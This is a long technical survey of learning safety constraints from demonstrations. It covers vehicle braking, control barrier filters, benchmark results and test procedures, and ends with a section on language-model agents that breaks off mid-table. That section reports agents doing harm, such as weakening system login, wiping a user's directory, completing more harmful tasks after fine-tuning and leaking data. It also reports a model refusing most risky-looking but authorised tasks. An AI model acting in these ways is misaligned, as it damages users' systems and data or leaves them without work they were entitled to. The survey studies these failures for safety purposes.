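Qadri and colleagues suggest learning the constraint on features that don't depend on the dynamics, as Anwar and colleagues did for Point. They add that the new system must be able to match the demonstrator's behaviour on those features. In the braking example, the feature would be distance to the wall. If one driver slowly parks a metre from the wall, her recording shows that this distance is permitted, and the learned boundary moves close to the wall. The van can park there too. But if every driver turns off the road 30 metres before the wall, the learned constraint forbids the last 30 metres. The demonstrations must therefore include slow approaches, and someone must know in advance that position is the right feature.

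*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) learns geometric constraints on keypoints, which are tracked points in the scene, separately from a model of how the keypoints move. A planner then enforces the constraints along the whole predicted path. Small prediction errors can add up to a violation, so the method estimates their size from held-out data and plans with a margin around the path. An engineer with a new robot could in principle replace the motion model and keep the constraints.

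Qadri and colleagues also propose collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. They expect this intersection to approximate the failure set, but they haven't tested it. It would achieve little in the braking example because the car's tube lies inside the van's, so the intersection is just the car's tube, which the engineer could have learned from the car alone. Intersection helps more when the vehicles have different weaknesses, for instance when one brakes well but steers badly and the other does the reverse. A state from which the first can't avoid a tree may then be safe for the second.

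Intersecting constraints, like taking the minimum of the ten separate fits in the maze, would remove some false ones but would also permit any hazard that even one fit missed. The more constraints an engineer intersects, the more likely it is that one of them misses a hazard.

Work on learning rewards suggests that varied dynamics can help. Villin and colleagues prove that demonstrations under suitably different dynamics can yield a reward that transfers to any dynamics. The number of demonstrations their guarantee requires doesn't grow with the number of dynamics available to choose from. Their method estimates one reward from all the demonstrations, whereas the intersection proposal fits a separate constraint for each set of dynamics. A joint fit seems more promising for constraints too, because safe behaviour recorded under any of the dynamics could then correct the shared estimate.

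Another approach is to prepare during training for the possibility that the dynamics are wrong. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) does this for rewards. It bounds how much worse a learner can do as a function of the distance between its own dynamics and the demonstrator's, and gives a more robust version of maximum-entropy reward learning. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (Xu and Liu, 2024) shows that a mismatch between training and deployment can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements, then extends the idea to constraints.

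In Xu and Liu's method, the policy trains against an opponent whose interference represents the error in the dynamics. The algorithm then adjusts the constraint until the resulting policies match the demonstrations. Xu and Liu report that the method works in discrete and continuous environments. Yue and colleagues object that it covers only a predefined set of dynamics that vary within narrow limits.

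The limits on the opponent determine how cautious the policy becomes. Suppose the opponent can weaken the car's brakes from 8 to 6 m/s². A policy that is safe against it keeps 33 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. That policy would still be safe in a car that brakes at 7 m/s², but it would crash the van. Widening the limits to 4 m/s² would protect the van but make every car keep 50 metres from the wall too. Robust training is therefore a good choice for wet roads and worn brakes, where an engineer can say how weak the braking might get. For a different kind of vehicle, it is better to learn a constraint on position and let a planner work out the braking.

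### How much reward a change of dynamics can cost

A soft constraint can become unsafe when the dynamics change, even if nothing else does. In an example from Yue and colleagues, simplified here by leaving out discounting, a shortcut passes through a square with a true cost of 1. The limit on expected cost is 0.8, so the demonstrator avoids the shortcut. The algorithm infers a cost of 0.85 for the square, which explains her choice equally well. In the target environment, an agent that takes the shortcut misses the square 10 percent of the time. The expected cost is then 0.765 under the learned function, which is within the limit, so the agent takes the shortcut and violates the true constraint, under which the expected cost is 0.9.

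For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues study how much performance can suffer when the true constraint stays the same and the dynamics change. They take the policy that is best under the true constraint and compare it with the policy that is best under the inferred one, scoring both with the inferred costs. A large gap means that the inferred constraint penalises behaviour that is actually permitted. Their proof bounds the gap in the target environment by

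$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2\eta}\left(d\,\sin\theta_{\max}+\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma}}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the gap with the new reward but the old dynamics, $d$ is the distance between the inferred and true costs, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the environment. (The theorem itself gives a simplified version, which can be smaller than this expression by a factor of up to about 1.5. The last step of the proof doesn't justify the difference.)

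The angle $\theta_{\max}$ measures how different the two sets of dynamics are. Some changes to a cost function, such as increases and decreases that cancel out, do not affect behaviour. For given dynamics, these changes form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. New dynamics tilt this plane because increases and decreases that used to cancel no longer do, and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the old plane and the new one. When the angle is zero, the same changes cancel in both environments, and errors in the inferred cost add nothing to the gap.

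The tube is roughly a change of this kind. For the van, a penalty for coming within 50 metres of the wall at 20 m/s is equivalent to a penalty for crashing, because the crash always follows. The two penalties differ for the car, since it can come that close at that speed and still stop.

The bound assumes that every possible policy spends at least some minimum share of its time in every permitted state, which is a strong assumption about exploration. A neighbour who always takes the high street violates it by spending no time on the towpath. An engineer using a simulator can satisfy it by starting each run in a state chosen at random from all the permitted ones, but a set of ordinary recordings won't.

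Even then, the bound is too loose to give a useful numerical estimate. One example is a grid like those in the paper, with 49 states, eight actions, a discount factor of 0.7 and rewards of up to 1. The bonus for random behaviour has a weight of 1, and the remaining constants have their most favourable values. If $\varepsilon_1$ is zero, a cost error of 0.1 and an angle of 10 degrees, the bound is about 0.08, which is a useful figure. But any positive $\varepsilon_1$ is multiplied by more than $10^{14}$. An engineer can still learn from the bound that similar dynamics and an accurate cost function both help, and that with an accurate enough cost function even very different dynamics would do little harm. The bound concerns lost performance, so a small value doesn't mean that the new policy is safe.

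### Using the tube to control the same system

An engineer who keeps the same vehicle benefits from a learned constraint that already includes the stopping distance. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai use such a constraint to build a safety filter, which changes an ordinary controller's proposed actions only as much as safety requires.

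The filter relies on a control barrier function $B$, which is positive in states where the system can remain safe and negative elsewhere. At every moment the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies, in a simple version,

$$\frac{dB}{dt}+kB\ \ge\ 0.$$

$B$ may fall quickly when it is large, but it must fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the system never crosses the boundary. For the van, a suitable function is its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance. With $k=1$ per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking at 70 metres, at least 2 m/s² at 60 metres, and the full 4 m/s² at 50 metres. A filter built for the car would require no braking until the van was 45 metres from the wall, which is too late for the van to stop.

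Yang and Sibai assume known dynamics and a reference controller that does the task without regard to safety. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the reference controller from random starting points, and use the current constraint to label each visited state as safe or unsafe.
2. Train a neural network to serve as $B$ on these labels.
3. Run the reference controller with the resulting filter, and compare the states it visits with those the demonstrator visits.
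4. Raise the cost of the states that only the filtered controller visits, lower the cost of the demonstrated ones, and repeat.

To save time, the experiments trained $B$ only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the algorithm searched a grid of possible actions and chose the one closest to the reference among those that didn't lead to a forbidden state.

The next table compares the method with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and with a filter trained on the true safety labels. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

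| Simulated system | ROCBF | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The learned constraint worked almost as well as the true labels on the pendulum and the car, but with it the quadrotor still collided in about one in six runs. This was partly because $B$ was not trained in every round, to save time. Training it in every round reduced collisions to 9.3 percent and raised the success rate to 87.6 percent.

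These tests favoured the method because the demonstrators were reference controllers with a safety filter, so they departed from the reference only when safety required it. A human driver who departs from it for other reasons would make the learned constraint too strict. Even in these tests, the constraint was too strict where demonstrations were missing. The demonstrations for the robot that can stop instantly stayed close to the obstacle, and the learned constraint marked regions far from it as unsafe.

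The results also depend heavily on the cost above which the algorithm labels a state unsafe. Yang and Sibai used cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the system, and recommend trying several values and keeping the one that works best on validation data. Collisions with a known obstacle are easy to count in a simulator. But for a harm that nobody has managed to define, such as driving too close to the car in front, an engineer would need another way to recognise failures before choosing the cutoff.

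## Testing an inferred constraint before relying on it

Suppose a robot watches a neighbour walk to the station along the high street and infers that every other street in town is closed. The true constraint closes only the goods yard. A robot obeying either constraint would take the neighbour's route to the station, so comparing its route with hers can't distinguish the two. An errand to the library would, because a robot obeying the learned constraint couldn't get there.

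Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested four methods on four small grids in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Three of the methods produced policies that closely matched the demonstrator's, but the constraints they inferred were very different from the true ones and usually too large. Two of the methods penalized large constraints, but this made little difference.

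### Counting both kinds of error

In a simulator, where the tester knows the true constraint, she can compare it with the learned one state by state. A false permission is an unsafe state that the learned constraint allows. A false prohibition is a safe state that it forbids. Here is an invented example with 10,000 test states, of which 100 are unsafe:

| | Learned constraint forbids | Learned constraint permits |
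|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states (100) | 40 | 60 |
| Safe states (9,900) | 50 | 9,850 |

The constraint classifies 9,890 of the 10,000 states correctly, an accuracy of 98.9 percent, but it misses 60 of the 100 hazardous states. A constraint that forbids nothing would have an accuracy of 99 percent.

Overlap is a better score because it ignores the 9,850 easy cases. Here it is 40/150, or 0.27. But overlap treats the two errors as equally bad. Suppose a stricter constraint catches 98 of the hazards and wrongly forbids 400 safe states:

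| Constraint | Accuracy | Overlap | Hazards missed | Safe states forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids nothing | 99.0% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| First constraint | 98.9% | 0.27 | 60% | 0.5% |
| Stricter constraint | 96.0% | 0.20 | 2% | 4.0% |

Most people would want the stricter constraint in a robot that could hurt someone, even though it has the lowest accuracy and a lower overlap than the first constraint. The last two columns are therefore worth reporting separately.

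The choice of test states also affects which errors a test can detect. Zhang and colleagues computed their maze overlaps at a grid of positions with the speed set to zero. The rule did not depend on speed, but their network received speed as an input and had to learn to ignore it. If the network had wrongly classified a forbidden position as allowed at high speed, this test would have missed the error.

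### What a trained policy adds

The stricter constraint forbids all but two hazards, but if one of those two is on the most rewarding route, a robot may cross it on every trip. The tester therefore has to train a new policy under the learned constraint and count how often that policy violates the true constraint.

Researchers count violations in different ways. A robot that enters a forbidden corner for one step of every 1,000-step run violates the constraint in 100 percent of runs but 0.1 percent of steps. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues counts runs with violations, while Zhang and colleagues count steps with violations, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

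A low violation rate can also mean that the robot is failing at its task. In one of the mazes, an imitation method spent only 0.1 percent of its time in forbidden areas, but it reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points. A test therefore needs to report reward and task success alongside violations.

A safer policy can come from a less accurate constraint. When Kim and colleagues taught a simulated ant to stay on one side of a sloping line, the slope learned in the first round of training was off by 0.052. The policy trained under that constraint was much safer than the demonstrator but earned about 570 less reward. By the tenth round, the slope was correct to three decimal places. The policy then earned slightly more reward than the demonstrator, but its safety advantage had halved.

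### A common set of tests

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested on environments and demonstrations they had made themselves. Liu and colleagues' benchmark gave them a shared set of environments: the four grids, five simulated robots and two highway tasks. Liu and colleagues added a known rule to each environment, trained an agent that was given the rule, and recorded its safe runs as demonstrations. To check that the rule mattered, they also confirmed that an agent trained without it would break it to earn more reward.

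Each robot's rule limits a single coordinate. Three robots must not go further back than −3, and a swimming robot must not go past 0.5. The hardest task is balancing a pole on a cart. The cart earns 1 per step at positions below −0.010 and only 0.1 at positions above zero, but positions below −0.015 are forbidden. The safe strip with full reward is only 0.005 wide, so a small error in the boundary either lets the cart into forbidden positions or keeps it from earning most of the reward.

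On the highway, the other cars follow recordings of real traffic in Germany. The demonstrator is still a program, because nobody knows exactly which rules the human drivers were following. The two rules are a top speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h) and a gap of at least 20 metres. The researchers had tried lower speed limits, but many of the recorded cars were already exceeding them at the start. When the required gap was 60 metres, even a program that was given the rule kept leaving the road to maintain the gap.

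The next table shows the share of runs with a violation and the average reward earned before any violation. GACL subtracts a learned penalty from the reward, BC2L trains a classifier, and MECL is the maximum-entropy method that Anwar and colleagues extended to neural networks. VICRL, introduced with the benchmark, learns a probability distribution over constraints.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
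|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 0% / 3,478 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,025 | 0% / 3,806 |
| Four-legged robot | 0% / 7,214 | 0% / 11,956 | 0% / 8,546 | 2% / 13,670 |
| Cart with pole | 100% / 0.85 | 58% / 5.73 | 73% / 1.02 | 39% / 6.64 |
| Two-legged walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 142 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
| Highway, speed | 14% / −19.1 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
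| Highway, gap | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

No method was best everywhere. GACL had the fewest violations on both highway tasks, but its rewards were by far the lowest because it often drove off the road. When both highway rules applied at once, violations stayed about the same and rewards fell sharply. Moderate random noise in the robots' movements did little harm, and it reduced violations for two methods by making their constraints stricter.

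These tests let researchers compare methods, but they ran each policy only in the environment its constraint came from, so a good score is weak evidence of how well the constraint would work in a new task.

### SafeQIL, which learns no constraint

Some methods skip the constraint and learn only a cautious policy, so there is nothing to compute an overlap from. SafeQIL, the method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, is one of these. A network estimates $\phi(s)$, the probability that state $s$ came from the demonstrations rather than from the agent's own practice. In effect, the agent then learns from a mixture of the task reward $r$ and a penalty for unfamiliar states:

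$$R(s,a)=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\ln\phi(s)$$

If the task reward is 1, the mixture is 0.89 when $\phi$ is 0.9, 0.15 when $\phi$ is 0.5, and −1.97 when $\phi$ is 0.1. The agent can still pass through a doubtful state if it leads back to familiar states. A second rule discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state above a similar demonstrated one, so that a large expected reward doesn't outweigh the doubt.

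The researchers tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety problems. A person used a keyboard to record 40 violation-free demonstrations per task. Each table cell gives the average reward, then the average cost, over three training runs.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
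| Circle inside a boundary | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30 to 93 percent lower than that of an agent with no constraint, and lower on every task than that of Anwar and colleagues' method. But the human had no cost, and earned more than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe VICRL's reward of −14.1 on the button task as a collapse and SafeQIL's −3.8 as avoiding one, though both look like failures next to the human's 14.1.

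The methods are ranked partly by a ratio, the percentage of cost removed divided by the percentage of reward lost. VICRL has the best ratio in the table, 1.78, on the circle task, where it removed 98.6 percent of the cost and lost 55.3 percent of the reward. A method that removed 2 percent of the cost and lost 1 percent of the reward would score higher, at 2, but would be almost as dangerous as no constraint.

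The researchers also tuned each method's settings separately for each task to improve this trade-off, as measured with the true cost. A team that doesn't know the true constraint can't tune this way, so it should expect worse results than those in the table.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Real demonstrators sometimes break the rule. In the benchmark, Liu and colleagues made 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations unsafe, and the learned policies committed more violations as that share rose. GACL and the classifier were affected most and MECL least, though MECL also got much worse at 80 percent. Hugessen and colleagues later kept violations near zero on a similar test with the two-legged runner, so the effect depends on the method.

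Like Scobee and Sastry's method, *ILCL* has no tolerance for unsafe demonstrations. A candidate rule's score drops to zero if any demonstration breaks it.

Inconsistent demonstrations can do harm even when every one is safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of their tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations, collected over several days, and retuned SafeQIL each time. Its cost on the goal task went from 34 in the original experiment to 30, 34 and 44 respectively. On the pushing task, it went from 57 to 58, 100 and 77. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's driving changed between sessions, so that similar situations came with conflicting actions. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the trend is uncertain, but there is no sign that more demonstrations helped.

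Kim and colleagues also added noise to the demonstrator's actions in the sloping-line task. As with the ant's speed limit, the algorithm no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy demonstrator and was just as safe.

This agrees with their guarantee for a single task, but "as safe as the demonstrator" is a relative standard. If the demonstrator breaks the rule on 5 percent of her steps, a policy that breaks it equally often meets that standard.

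The guarantee also doesn't extend to new tasks. Suppose the true line has a slope of 0.50 and the learned line has a slope of 0.48, with the permitted ground above it. Ten metres out, the learned constraint wrongly permits a strip 0.2 metres wide, which the ant may never have had a reason to enter. On a task that sends it 100 metres out, the strip is 2 metres wide. The original policy's safety record doesn't measure this risk, so a constraint inferred from imperfect demonstrations needs its own test on the new task.

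### A test in order

A team with a simulator and a known true constraint could proceed like this:

1. Before fitting anything, set aside whole tasks with their demonstrations, and at least one change of dynamics.
2. Train one agent with no constraint and one with the true constraint. The first should break the rule, and the second should manage the task safely. Otherwise the test can't reveal much.
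3. Fit the constraint, then fix its cutoff and all other settings using only the data that will be available in real use.
4. Check whether the constraint accepts the safe demonstrations from the tasks set aside.
5. Count false permissions and false prohibitions, including at high speeds and near boundaries, and repeat the count with slightly higher and lower cutoffs.
6. Train new policies under the constraint on the original task, with several random seeds, and record violations, reward and task success.
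7. Repeat step 6 with a new reward, then with new dynamics, then with both. Changing them separately first makes a failure easier to explain.

When a policy violates the true constraint, the tester should first check whether it obeyed the learned one, because the planner or the policy training may be at fault instead. Running the same planner with the true constraint gives a baseline. In one of Zhang and colleagues' mazes, the planner spent 6.0 percent of its time in forbidden areas with the true map and 9.3 percent with the learned one, so most of the violations probably came from the controller cutting corners. In the maze with a round obstacle, the figures were 0 and 8.0 percent, which suggests that the learned map was at fault.

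The cutoff is worth checking separately because a small change to it can undo a perfect result. If a network gives every hazard a cost of 0.55 and every safe state a cost of 0.45, a cutoff of 0.5 makes no mistakes, but a cutoff of 0.6 allows every hazard and a cutoff of 0.4 forbids every state.

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The robot copies the demonstrations but can't do a new task | False prohibitions where no demonstrator went | Ask for a safe demonstration through the blocked place |
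| Violations are near zero and reward collapses | The constraint is too strict, or policy training failed | Train the same way under the true constraint |
| Results change sharply with the cutoff | Hazards and safe states have similar costs | Plot both error rates against the cutoff |
| The policy breaks the true rule but not the learned one | False permission | Find the states involved and add a task whose best route crosses them |
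| The policy breaks both rules | Planner, controller or a multiplier that is too low | Run the planner with the true constraint, or train for longer |
| Violations appear only after the dynamics change | The constraint includes the old system's stopping distance | Compare the boundary at low and high speed |
| More demonstrations make results worse | Unsafe or inconsistent demonstrators | Fit each person or session separately and compare |

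### When nobody knows the true constraint

Outside a simulator, a team usually has no true constraint to compare with the inferred one, but it can still test for false prohibitions by recording safe demonstrations of new tasks, preferably by different people, and counting how many violate the inferred constraint. If none of 60 independent demonstrations violates it, the team can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of similar ones would.

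False permissions are much harder to find, because safe recordings contain no violations. The team can check that the constraint forbids known dangers, such as recorded near misses. It can also train a policy in simulation, find where the policy gains reward by going somewhere no demonstrator went, and ask experienced people whether those moves are acceptable. This focuses the review on relevant moves, but reviewers can find only the dangers they recognise.

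A team can also test its inference method by adding a made-up constraint to its simulator, generating demonstrations that obey it, and checking whether the algorithm finds it. Success is evidence that the method can find constraints of that kind from that amount of data, but the real constraint may be of a different kind.

Supervised trials provide the most direct evidence, but they are slow. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 breaks the rule, a team needs about 3,000 consecutive runs without a violation. The runs have to match the conditions of real use, and someone has to be able to recognise a violation.

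## Learning safety costs for language-model agents from demonstrations

A language-model agent uses a model such as GPT or Claude to read a request, call tools and read the results until the task is finished. Users write the request in ordinary language and leave out most of the safety rules. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, argue that nobody could list every relevant constraint in an instruction. They searched for harmless rewordings of ordinary computer tasks that would lead agents to do damage, and found them for Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5 percent of their operating-system scenarios. In one case, an agent asked to set up a single restricted account turned on password login for the whole machine. Experienced administrators routinely avoid such mistakes, so recordings of their work might supply the missing rules.

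### Files, tool calls and what the agent can't see

For a tool-using agent, the state is the conversation so far and the condition of the files and services it can reach. The actions are tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email, and the dynamics are how those files and services respond. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's job in nearly the same terms as a constrained Markov decision process. The agent should complete as many authorised tasks as possible while keeping the share of runs with a forbidden side effect below a limit.

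A robot in a simulated maze usually knows its position, but a tool-using agent sees only part of its state. It may learn who owns a folder only after listing the contents, so whether an action is permissible can depend on information it has not yet looked up. A cost function for such an agent therefore needs the whole history as input, and even the history may not contain enough information.

The cost should also depend on what a command does, not on its wording. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, note that an agent can delete a file with `rm`, `unlink`, a line of Python or many other commands. A routine build command can also run a hidden script that reads the user's passwords. A learned cost on `rm` would miss both the other ways of deleting a file and the hidden script. A cost on losing the file would cover every way of deleting it, much as a constraint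 on distance to the wall suits both the car and the van.

### Do the premises hold?

The reward is known for some agent tasks, such as freeing disk space or making a program pass its tests, but not for many others. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a web form that appears to be submitted but gives no sign of whether each field was filled in correctly. Existing methods for unknown rewards keep the agent close to what demonstrators have done.

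Competent demonstrators are also hard to find, especially among models. Yang and colleagues built matched versions of each task, including one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but is unauthorised. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5 percent of the unauthorised tasks but completed only 28.7 percent of the risky-looking authorised ones. Most of those authorised tasks were feasible, since an uncensored 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 90.2 percent of them, though it behaved safely on only 66.4 percent of the unauthorised ones. Anyone who treated GPT-5.5 as a competent demonstrator would infer a constraint that is far too conservative.

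Several flawed demonstrators can sometimes make up for one another's gaps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes a small language-model experiment on inferring a reward from five demonstrators, each able to use only a different one of five arithmetic tools. Pooling demonstrations wouldn't help if all the demonstrators had the same gap, for instance if no administrator ever deleted an expired backup.

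The third premise is that the learner has a list of the actions the demonstrator could have taken instead. Some simulated environments offer a short menu of actions, but a command line accepts an unlimited number of commands. Zhang, Chen and colleagues address this by prompting the model itself for a few alternatives at each step of a demonstration, running them and recording what happens. A constraint learner could do the same and keep the alternatives that earn more reward than the demonstrator's action. It would still miss anything the model didn't propose. If the model never proposes deleting backups, for example, the learned constraint may leave them unprotected, and a different model using that constraint could delete them.

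Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that most real environments for language agents lack reliable simulators and standard ways to reset them, which makes it difficult to try policies safely. The alternating loop described earlier learns to forbid a shortcut only after a policy has taken it. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the cases where they could tell whether the damage was reversible, 40 percent could not be fully reversed.

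They also built a partial solution, a filesystem called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes back until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command changed and return to an earlier snapshot. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. With such a filesystem, a policy could delete a backup during training without anyone losing data. YoloFS can't make an agent forget a password it has read, so it has to block that kind of access beforehand.

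### What imitation misses

Developers usually train agents on demonstrations by imitation, so the agent never sees the results of actions the demonstrators didn't take. For example, a thousand recordings of administrators clearing caches include none in which someone deletes a backup and a later recovery fails.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues use the sampled alternatives to fill this gap. One version of their method trains the model to predict the result of each alternative. Another has the model explain why the demonstrated action was better, for example because a $30 shirt exceeds the shopper's $20 budget. With Llama-3.1-8B, prediction raised success on a shopping task from 47.3 to 58.6 percent, and explanations raised success on travel planning from 17.2 to 32.2 percent. These figures measure task success, not safety, and the shopper had stated the budget in the request. Explanations helped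 less when the researchers sampled many alternatives, because some of those were also good actions.

Imitating harmless behaviour can make an agent less safe. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained five models on ordinary web or coding demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on normal web tasks rose from 2 to 22 percent, but its completion rate on harmful web tasks also rose, from 24 to 62 percent, and its refusal rate on them fell from 32 to 8 percent. All five models completed more harmful tasks after training. Demonstrators in such datasets rarely meet a harmful request, so they give the model no refusals to copy.

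Removing harmful actions from the demonstrations may not be enough either. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a Llama 3.3 70B model leaked information in 4.6 percent of test scenarios before training. After training on trajectories from an adversarial source, it leaked in about 24 percent, whether or not the researchers had filtered out the harmful actions. A model trained on tool-use examples that were benign from the start leaked in 15.5 percent. All these models are fairly old, and newer ones may leak less.

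### Administrators who never delete backups

Suppose a company records its administrators dealing with full disks. They always clear the caches, which frees 40 GB. They never delete the backups, which would free 300 GB, or the old logs, which would free 15 GB. If the reward is the space freed, the backups correspond to route A, the caches to B and the logs to C. The backups look forbidden, but we can't tell whether the logs are.

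But the assumed reward may be wrong. If the administrators only wanted to silence an alarm that stops once 25 GB is free, clearing the caches was enough and they had no use for the other 260 GB, so leaving the backups alone would not be evidence of a rule against deleting them. The informative recordings are those in which clearing the caches didn't free enough space and someone spent an afternoon moving files to another machine, even though 300 GB of backups were on the disk.

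Even then, several other explanations remain:

| Possible reason for leaving the backups | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Their accounts had no permission to delete them | Repeat the task with an account that does |
| They always run the same clean-up script | Set a task the script can't solve |
| They didn't know where the backups were or how big | Show them the size and purpose of every folder first |
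| A rule protects the backups | Rule out the other reasons, then ask them |

More recordings from the same team won't help much in telling habits apart from safety constraints. Shah and colleagues' method separates shared constraints from individual preferences, but if everyone learned the job from the same script, it can't distinguish a shared habit from a shared constraint.

### The same agent on another server

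Now an engineer moves the agent to a second server. The backups there are in a folder called `archive7`, while `backup_test` contains files nobody needs. Deleted files stay in a recycle folder for 30 days.

A constraint tied to the word "backup" wrongly protects the leftovers and leaves the real backups unprotected. Names and appearances can mislead capable agents too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. A rule that allowed deleting only temporary copies wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent was wrong about which files were temporary. So the agent needs the right rule and a reliable way to tell what it applies to, such as checking the backup schedule.

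The recycle folder changes the dynamics. On the first server, deleting a backup destroyed it, so "never delete a backup" and "never destroy a backup" forbade the same actions. On the second, an agent can delete a backup and restore it a week later. If the recycle folder is on the same disk, deleting the backup frees no space, so the tempting action is to empty the folder. The demonstrations can't show an administrator declining to do that, because the first server had no recycle folder. A constraint on deleting would let the agent empty the folder and permanently destroy the backup, even though it forbids the deletion that could be undone.

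The constraint that transfers should be on the outcome, such as "at least one recoverable copy of this data must remain". But this may still be too lax if the company needs to restore its database within minutes and someone first has to find the backup in a recycle folder. The demonstrations from the first server can't show whether such a backup is good enough, because deletion there was always permanent.

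### Which demonstrations would settle it

Yang and colleagues designed their matched tasks for evaluation, but the tasks are also a good model for the extra demonstrations. They keep the tools and workflow the same and vary how risky a task looks independently of whether it is authorised. For the backups, the folder's name should vary independently of its contents. The administrators should have permission to delete everything, know what each folder contains, and need more space than deleting the caches would free.

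| Folder name | Contents | If the rule is about names | If the rule is about the last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `backup` | Only copy of the database | Leave it | Leave it |
| `backup` | Expired duplicate | Leave it | Delete it |
| `archive7` | Only copy of the database | Delete it | Leave it |
| `archive7` | Expired duplicate | Delete it | Delete it |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the rules. If the constraint is hard and a well-informed administrator deletes the expired duplicate in `backup`, that one demonstration shows the name alone doesn't make a folder off limits. Her leaving `archive7` alone is weaker evidence, because she might have had another reason.

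The engineer should then repeat the tasks on a server that has a recycle folder and enough spare storage elsewhere that deletion frees space immediately. If the administrators move a current backup to the recycle folder but never empty it, the rule probably prohibits permanent loss. If they won't move it, the rule probably requires a backup that is ready to use. The old logs need a separate task in which deleting them is the best remaining option.

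A language model could suggest which rules to compare. In *LCO* (2026), for example, a model uses the task description, without any demonstrations, to propose constraints such as "do not delete protected files".

### Danger zones in a five-by-five text world

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, came closest to testing this kind of learning on a language model. Their framework learns a reward function and one or more constraint functions from positive text demonstrations and negative ones, such as a conversation in which the model insults the user. It adjusts the functions so that positive demonstrations are likely under the reward and negative ones are unlikely under the reward minus the cost. It then trains a policy to earn reward while keeping the learned costs low, with special attention to the worst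 outcomes.

Negative demonstrations make dangers easier to infer than in standard inverse constraint learning, because they show someone encountering the danger. The algorithm doesn't have to infer it from a reward the demonstrator passed up.

The experiment was much simpler than the framework. An agent had to cross a grid of 25 rooms from one corner to the opposite one. It read sentences such as "You are in room (2, 3)" and could go north, south, east or west. Room (2, 2) was a danger zone, and after 100 rounds of training the researchers added another at (3, 3), as if a fire had spread. (The caption of their map puts the two zones at (1, 1) and (2, 2).) The researchers set the reward themselves (1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise), so the experiment didn't test whether the framework can infer a reward.

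In the basic version, the learned constraint was a table of 100 probabilities, one for each combination of room and direction. Training pushed the probability towards 0 for every move in a safe trajectory and towards 1 for every move in a trajectory that entered a danger zone. This also penalised harmless moves made before the agent reached the danger, which may be why some safe moves ended up with slightly raised probabilities. The test subtracted a fixed half of the predicted probability from the reward for each move instead of imposing a separate limit.

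Chua and colleagues compared the learned constraint with no constraint and with a hand-coded one that always used the current danger zones. They repeated the comparison with DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT. The table gives averages over ten trials. Success is the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal within 50 steps without entering a danger zone. An agent can enter danger zones several times in a run, so the violation figure can exceed 1.

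| Agent | Success, before | Violations, before | Success, after | Violations, after |
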